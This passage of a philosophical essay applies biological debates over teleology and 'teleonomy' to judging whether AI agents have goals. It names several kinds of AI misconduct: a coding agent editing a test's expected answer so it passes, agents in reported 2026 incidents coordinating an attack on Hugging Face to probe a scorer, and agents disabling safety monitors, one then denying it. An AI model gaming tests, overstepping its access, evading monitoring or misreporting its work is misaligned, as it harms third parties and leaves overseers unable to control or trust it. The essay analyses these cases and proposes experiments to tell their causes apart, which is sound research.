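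Research on mice found that brain cells track the animal's progress through a task, whatever the goal is. An animal might therefore reach a goal without representing it. The same could be true of an AI system that has learned how coding tasks usually go. It might search for an error, make a change and run the tests because each step normally follows the last, without representing working code as the goal.

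CoinRun shows that researchers can also find the wrong goal inside a system. The agent's network had two outputs, an *actor* that chose moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward was coming. The critic helped to train the actor but did not choose the agent's moves. A researcher who looked for the agent's goal in the critic might conclude that the agent wanted to be at the end wall, because the critic's estimates rose near the wall and did not noticeably depend on whether a coin was visible. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

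### Whether observers project goals

Okasha raises the possibility that people project goal-directedness onto nature. He notes that biologists outside neuroscience and psychology seldom use the term, and that the processes it is supposed to cover have little in common. Knowing how a salamander regrows a leg does not help us understand how a salmon finds its stream. Psychologists have also found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none.

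Projection may be harmless, since attributing a goal to a system can be useful without being literally true. A MEG score fits this view because it measures how useful the attribution is for prediction.

Projectivism gives a reason to distrust first impressions of an AI's goals. Unlike a tadpole developing into a frog, a language model readily writes things like "I want to get this test passing", using words it learned from people who did want things. It would therefore give a strong impression of having a goal whether or not it had one.

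Projectivism about the whole class is compatible with some of its members having goals. Okasha accepts that some animals act on represented goals, partly because they share an evolutionary history with humans and partly because their brains are similar to ours. Neither reason applies to a neural network, so the evidence has to come from the network itself. The Sokoban experiments provide some evidence of this kind, because changing the agent's stored route changed where it went. That result doesn't depend on how the agent's behaviour looks to observers.

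Dennett would reject the question of whether a system really has goals or only behaves as if it had them. He sees no sharp line between the two and thinks what matters is whether the intentional stance is useful. Okasha agrees that there may well be no sharp line, since most biological traits come in degrees, but he points out that there are still clear cases on both sides. It is still a mistake to explain *Portia*'s detours by planning. If a system could lack real goals yet behave in every way as though it had them, no experiment on its behaviour could reveal the lack.

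Even on Dennett's view, some attributions are better than others. During training, "it wants the coin" and "it heads right" predicted the CoinRun agent's behaviour equally well, but only "it heads right" continued to predict it when the coin moved. Rajcic and Søgaard rightly say that several interpretations can be valid at once if each predicts well in its own context, although deploying a system usually changes the context. A developer about to give the coding agent an unfamiliar project needs to know which attribution will still hold there, but the agent's record on old projects may fit several equally well.

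## Whether "teleonomy" is a useful replacement for "teleology"

A developer who isn't sure whether the coding agent has goals might want a word that describes its behaviour without implying an answer. "Teleonomic" began as such a word, but it soon acquired other meanings, some of which do imply one.

### How the meaning spread

The psychologist Floyd Allport used "teleonomic" in 1937, twenty-one years before Pittendrigh. He disliked explaining what people do by their traits. If the only sign of a woman's kindness is that she does kind things, her kindness doesn't explain why she does them. Allport preferred to describe what a person seems to be trying to do, without supposing that some inner force drives her. Enough of these descriptions might reveal a law of her behaviour, and *nomos* is Greek for law. Nahas found no evidence that Pittendrigh knew of Allport's word, and Pittendrigh said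 he had coined the term himself.

Pittendrigh wanted biologists to be able to say that a behaviour is directed at an end without implying that the end causes it. He attributed that mistake to Aristotle, who, as Hennig points out, distinguished the end a thing serves from the cause that produces it. Pittendrigh also thought that engineers had made purpose-talk respectable by building machines that seek a target, and he later named the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth and colleagues as an influence. He applied "teleonomic" very widely. He thought anything organised is organised for some goal, and his examples included an army and a room.

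In 1966 the evolutionary biologist George C. Williams used "teleonomy" for the scientific study of adaptation. He doubted Pittendrigh's assumption that biologists could simply see what a structure is for, and wanted agreed standards for showing it. In 1970 Jacques Monod used the word for a property of living things, which he described as having the project of conserving and multiplying their species. Mayr complained that this made "teleonomic" mean much the same as "adapted", and he restricted the term to processes that a program controls.

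These writers would disagree about simple cases.

| Writer | Meaning | Is a turtle's flipper teleonomic? | Is a coding agent's edit teleonomic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allport | Described by what someone seems to be trying to do | No, it isn't behaviour | Yes, if the method extends beyond people |
| Pittendrigh | Directed at an end, whatever the explanation | Yes | Yes |
| Williams | Belonging to the study of adaptation | Yes | Only if training produces adaptations |
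| Monod | Serving a living thing's project | Yes | No, the agent isn't alive |
| Mayr | Controlled by a program | No, it isn't a process | Yes by his definition, no by his later view of artefacts |

### Keeping the word for description

Pittendrigh's term "teleonomic" left open what explains a behaviour, but Mayr restricted it to behaviour controlled by a program. Hennig thinks Mayr's definition defeated the purpose of the word. If biologists discovered that no program controls a turtle's swim ashore, the swim would be teleonomic in Pittendrigh's sense but not in Mayr's.

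Hennig also denies that different causes produce different kinds of goal-directedness. A real heart and an artificial one have the function of pumping blood in the same sense of "function", although one got it from evolution and the other from engineers. This is a fair criticism if Mayr meant that a turtle and a person are directed at their goals in different ways. But there can be good reasons to classify by cause. Doctors distinguish bacterial from viral pneumonia because the treatments differ, even when the symptoms are similar. Mayr could classify by cause too, and would only need a neutral word, such as "goal-directed", for what the cases have in common.

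Hennig's own proposal uses the word "by" to distinguish two kinds of ends. A woman chopping wood is making firewood by chopping it. She may want the firewood for a fire, but she isn't yet making a fire by chopping wood. Hennig calls making firewood an *internal end* of her action, because it can describe what she is doing as well as explain it. Making a fire is an *external end*, which can only explain it. The distinction also applies to animals. A bird builds a nest by arranging sticks, but it doesn't lay eggs by building a nest. Hennig would use "teleonomy" for talk of internal ends and "teleology" for talk of ends in general.

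This rule helps anyone writing up an AI agent's misconduct. When the coding agent changes the expected answer in a test file, the writer can report straight away that it is making the test pass by doing so. Whether it wanted to please the user or to collect a reward is a question about an external end, and needs further evidence.

But the rule depends on what observers already know. Hennig admits that one person may see an animal eating where another sees only that it moves its jaws. Observers are more likely to disagree about what they have seen a new kind of software agent do, because nobody has as much experience of it as people have of animals eating.

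Hennig's usage also removes a distinction that Mayr cared about. Hennig argues that every description of a process refers to where the process is going. Something that is falling over, for instance, has not yet reached the ground. On this view, "the iron is cooling to room temperature" is a teleonomic description, just like "the turtle is swimming to the beach". Hennig can accept this because he thinks teleonomy is a way of talking and not a class of things, but anyone who wants to distinguish the iron from the turtle will need another word.

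### The case for dropping the word

"Teleonomy" appealed to biologists who did not want to be associated with Driesch and Bergson. As late as 1961, Mayr insisted that when evolutionary biologists ask why a feature exists, they mean "how come?" and not "what for?" In the 1970s, Wright and other philosophers showed that one answer, such as what earlier kidneys did, can answer both questions. The botanist Asa Gray had seen something similar in 1874, when he praised Darwin for bringing natural science back to teleology. Darwin replied that the remark especially pleased him.

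If explanations by natural selection are respectable teleology, biologists no longer need a separate word to distance their explanations from it. Critics of "teleonomy" add that the word may now do harm by suggesting that teleological explanation is unscientific. The word is now roughly a synonym for "goal-directedness", except that there is no agreement on what it covers. To decide whether a tadpole's growth is teleonomic, a biologist must first decide what counts as a goal, and the word doesn't help with that. It also never became common. The behavioural scientist Nicholas Thompson wrote in 1987 that it had not caught on.

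A defender could reply that "teleonomy" would at least separate the behaviour from its explanation, since "teleology" can mean either. The critics answer that context nearly always shows which is meant. That is probably true among biologists, but it is less true of statements about AI. An engineer may write "the agent edited the test to make it pass" as a description, and a newspaper reader may take it as a claim about motive. But the word "teleonomic" is unlikely to help that reader. The engineer would do better to write that the agent edited the test, that the test then passed, and that nobody yet knows why the agent did it.

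### Two attempts at revival

The biologist Peter Corning has tried to revive the word "teleonomy" by giving it a role in evolution. Mayr had separated the immediate causes of a behaviour, such as hormones, from its evolutionary causes. Corning thinks this separation made goal-directed behaviour look like only a product of selection, when it is also one of selection's causes. For example, if some starlings began to winter in a colder place, selection would start to favour those that cope well with cold.

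Corning is right about this, but few Darwinians would deny it, since what animals do obviously affects which of them survive. A more interesting question is how often animals redirect their own evolution. Biologists can study that under more specific headings, such as niche construction, in which organisms alter their surroundings and so change the selection pressures they face. Calling the starlings' choice of winter quarters "teleonomic" tells us nothing more than calling it "behaviour".

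A more technical revival tries to rebuild Mayr's categories on the *free energy principle*, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. The theory treats an animal as if it had a model, m, of how hidden states of the world, s, produce its observations, o. The animal's beliefs about the hidden states are a set of probabilities, Q(s), and its *free energy* is

F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o, m)] − ln P(o | m)

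The first term measures how far the beliefs are from those the observation justifies, and it is zero when they match. The second term, with its minus sign, is the *surprisal*, which is higher for less probable observations. An animal can reduce F by changing its beliefs, or by acting so that it observes something less surprising.

Suppose a woman's cup of tea is equally likely to be too hot or drinkable. Steam rises from tea that is too hot 80 per cent of the time, and from drinkable tea 20 per cent of the time. She sees steam, which had a probability of 0.5, so the surprisal is 0.69. If she still thinks the chances are even, the first term is 0.22 and F is 0.92. If she decides that the tea is 80 per cent likely to be too hot, the first term is 0 and F falls to 0.69.

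The theory can also describe the tea as minimising free energy while it cools, so minimising free energy can't be what makes the woman purposeful. The proposed difference is that her model extends into the future and includes the effects of things she might do. She can therefore choose by *expected free energy*, which is an action's expected cost minus the information it should provide. A cautious sip is unlikely to burn her badly, and it would tell her whether to add milk. If the sip settled the question completely, the information would be worth 0.50 on the same scale. Neither the tea nor natural selection has a model of what would happen if it did something else.

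This gives a precise meaning to one of Mayr's contrasts, between purposive behaviour and cooling or evolution, but it doesn't restore the category between them. A young starling that flies on an inherited heading need not compare the results of flying elsewhere, so the test groups it with the cooling tea, although Mayr introduced programs largely to separate such cases. The proposal also uses "teleology" and "teleonomy" interchangeably, so any clarity it brings does not come from the newer word. To apply the test to an AI agent, researchers would have to find out whether the network represents the outcomes of its possible actions. Researchers investigated something very similar in the Sokoban experiments without mentioning teleonomy.

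### Two statements from 2026

The vocabulary might still be useful if it improved what people write about real AI systems. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test used a shared message board to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, read the agents' messages and reasoning, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the test.

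In October OpenAI disclosed that two agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs. One, a GPT-6 Astra agent, removed its monitor and then denied doing so. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring.

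The table restates METR's conclusion and the Astra case as four kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim | The attack on Hugging Face | The removed monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Teleomatic | Physical law alone brought the agents' activity to Hugging Face | Physical law alone left the monitor missing |
| Teleonomic | The agents' weights and stored text directed them at information about the scorer | The agent's weights and instructions directed it at finishing the job, or at escaping the monitor |
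| Adaptive | The agents investigate scorers because this brought reward in training | The agent removes monitors because this, or something like it, brought reward in training |
| Purposive | The agents represented knowledge of the scorer as a goal and attacked to get it | The agent represented a finished job, or freedom from the monitor, as a goal and acted to bring it about |

Supporting the teleomatic claims would require evidence that the weights made no difference, so that quite different networks on the same machines would have produced the same outcome. Nobody has a reason to expect that. More realistically, the monitor may have disappeared by accident. The Astra agent was copying code from another project at the time, and if that project had no monitor, copying it wholesale might have overwritten the existing one. Investigators could test this by putting an unrelated file in the monitor's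 place and repeating the job to see whether that file vanished too. Such an accident wouldn't be teleomatic, because a program would still have controlled the copying.

Mayr's distinction between a goal and an end point is more useful. METR reports that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs terminated on 12 July. That was an end point, and the date doesn't show whether the agents had found what they were looking for.

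Researchers could test the teleonomic claim about Hugging Face by restarting some of the agents from saved text and adding a full description of how the scorer worked. If the agents then lost interest in Hugging Face, this would suggest that they had been after that information. In the October case, the word "teleonomic" cannot express the choice OpenAI was trying to make between an agent that follows instructions too zealously and one that evades monitoring. Both are teleonomic, because both act under the control of their weights and the text they have received.

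The adaptive claims need evidence about training. METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, so its conclusion about motive doesn't explain why the agents were inclined to investigate scorers at all. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) warns that the persistence of models built for long tasks gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A plausible explanation for the removed monitor is that training rewarded getting past obstacles, and monitors are sometimes obstacles. Researchers could compare copies of a model from before and after such training on a job where a monitor gets in the way. They would also have to check whether removing monitors had itself earned reward. If it hadn't, the habit would be a by-product of persistence.

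METR's evidence is strongest for the purposive claim. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to generate the secret codes, or "flags", that the test asked them to capture. They did not simply submit them, because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. A nonexistent check can't send signals, so the agents must have been responding to their own representation of it, either in their networks or in their written notes. The salmon that swims home to a dried-up stream is a similar case. The agents' behavior supports a purposive reading in Okasha's sense, which doesn't require the representation to be conscious.

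METR attributes the motive to the attack as a whole, but the 700 agents may not all have shared it. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced to it. Some agents may have been doing a job for another agent without caring how the scorer worked. To find out, researchers would have to test agents individually, for example by cancelling an agent's assignment and seeing whether the agent continued the search.

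The two explanations of the October cases also predict different behavior. An overzealous agent should remove a monitor that blocks its work, remove other obstacles just as readily, and leave alone a monitor that doesn't get in its way. An agent that evades monitoring should sometimes remove even a monitor that doesn't get in its way, including when this slows its work. The published details are ambiguous. The other agent, based on GPT-6.1 Sol, switched off security alerts after being told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. If the alerts went out through that app, it may have followed the instruction too literally. The Astra agent's denial looks more like concealment, but an agent can also misreport its work because it has lost track of what it did.

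In both cases, most of the useful information is in the plain restatements. They identify a particular goal and whose it might be, and suggest an experiment, and they would do this equally well without the table's first column. The categories are useful as a checklist, since someone who goes through them will notice that METR's statement doesn't mention training. An investigator can use the checklist privately and then publish the plain restatements.

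### "Merely teleonomic"

If the Astra agent's behaviour was teleonomic, it doesn't follow that the agent had no real goal or that there was nothing to worry about. Calling the behaviour "merely teleonomic" seems to imply one or the other, and someone might prefer the technical word because it sounds reassuring.

Mayr defined a teleonomic process as one that has a goal, whereas Pittendrigh used the word to describe a direction without taking a position on what lies behind it. The dismissive reading probably comes from biologists who used "teleonomic" for purpose-talk they did not want anyone to take literally. It also has a philosophical version, which Ammann (2021) discusses in *On the nature of purpose*. In an exchange of letters with Dennett, the philosopher Alex Rosenberg argued that Darwin had explained purpose away. Rosenberg thought purposes are illusions with no effect on the physical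 world. Dennett replied that they are real enough to have effects, because representing a purpose changes what people do. For example, a child may eat an apple every day because a parent has said that apples are good for her.

Dennett has the stronger argument where a represented purpose can be shown to change behaviour. But calling the goal an illusion doesn't change what the agent will do next, so even an engineer who agreed with Rosenberg would have to keep the agent from tampering with the monitor.

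Being teleonomic doesn't make a process harmless either. A mosquito that follows a sleeper's breath to her skin is teleonomic by Mayr's definition, and it may give her malaria. A goal-directed process can be harder to stop than an accident. If the monitor vanished only because of how the agent copied some files, fixing the copying would solve the problem. But an agent directed at finishing its job might find another way around the monitor, even if avoiding oversight wasn't one of its goals.

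It still matters which goal the agent has. An overzealous agent might leave the monitor alone if it were clearly instructed to keep monitoring on. An agent trying to escape oversight might obey the same instruction only while it believed somebody was checking.
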